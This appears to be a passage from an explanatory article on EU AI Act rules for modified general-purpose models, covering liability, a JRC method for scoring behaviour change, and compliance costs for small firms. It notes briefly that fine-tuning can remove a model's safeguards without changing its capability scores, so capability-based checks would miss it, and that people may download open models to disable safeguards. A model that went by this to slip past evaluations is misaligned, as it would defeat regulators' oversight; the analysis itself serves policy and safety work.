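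Provider status could also affect who must pay compensation. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that a new provider under the AI Act should automatically meet the directive's test of substantial modification. The new manufacturer could then have to pay for deaths, injuries and some damage to property or data, though not for defects in parts it hadn't altered. If courts agree, a lower threshold for provider status would also make more modifiers liable as manufacturers.

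### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could instead compare the model before and after the modification. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to do this.

Their preferred method scores both versions in the four domains of ability that Burden's related framework uses to measure generality, then adds up the absolute differences. If the original scores 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 3.1, and the modified version scores 3.2, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.3, the total is 0 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6. Successive changes in the same direction accumulate, so this method could detect the combined effect of several small modifications.

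The other method compares the two models' answers to each question. Two models could both get 80 out of 100 questions right but make completely different mistakes. Their ability scores might be identical, but comparing individual answers would reveal the difference. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this method better for narrow changes but too dependent on the choice of questions for judging a general-purpose model as a whole.

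The preferred method has a serious gap, because a model can lose its safeguards without becoming more or less capable. The model's four scores might hardly change even if it started giving malicious advice. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding a profile of those tendencies, but leave this to future work.

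They don't set a threshold for either method, and they regard choosing one as mainly a policy decision. They also outline experiments to test whether indicators that are easier to measure, such as compute or the amount of data, predict changes in behaviour. The Commission adopted its one-third rule without waiting for such experiments.

### What a small firm could apply

The triage firm could apply the one-third rule in a few minutes. It needs the model's parameter count, the amount of data the firm trained it on, and either the original compute or the substitute figure. If the model provider keeps the parameter count secret, a rough guess would be enough to show that training on a million notes stays far below the threshold. A consequence scan would take longer, but a few engineers and an emergency doctor could do it. The main problem is that the firm would be judging its own work and would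 have a reason to find no major risk.

Measuring behaviour would be harder, because the firm would need a large set of graded questions, access to both versions of the model and an official threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that testing may be "moderately burdensome" unless researchers find reliable indicators that are easier to measure. The full version of their question-by-question method also uses the probability the model assigns to each answer, which a company renting access may not be able to see. A simpler version uses only the answers, but it predicts the effects of a change less accurately.

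The European Commission says it spares most modifiers so that the "vast majority" of developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation. This is a good reason not to treat every firm that fine-tunes a model as its provider. A lower threshold would cover many harmless projects, and the documentation duties wouldn't necessarily make anyone repeat a safety test. The case for exempting firms from testing is much weaker. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls even a model provider's duties manageable, and a short test of safeguards after fine-tuning could be less of a burden.

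Original providers could supply that test with their models, and run it themselves when customers fine-tune on their servers. This would help firms that damage safeguards by accident. It would do little about someone who downloads an open model to disable its safeguards. A regulator would have to find that person before it could enforce any duty.
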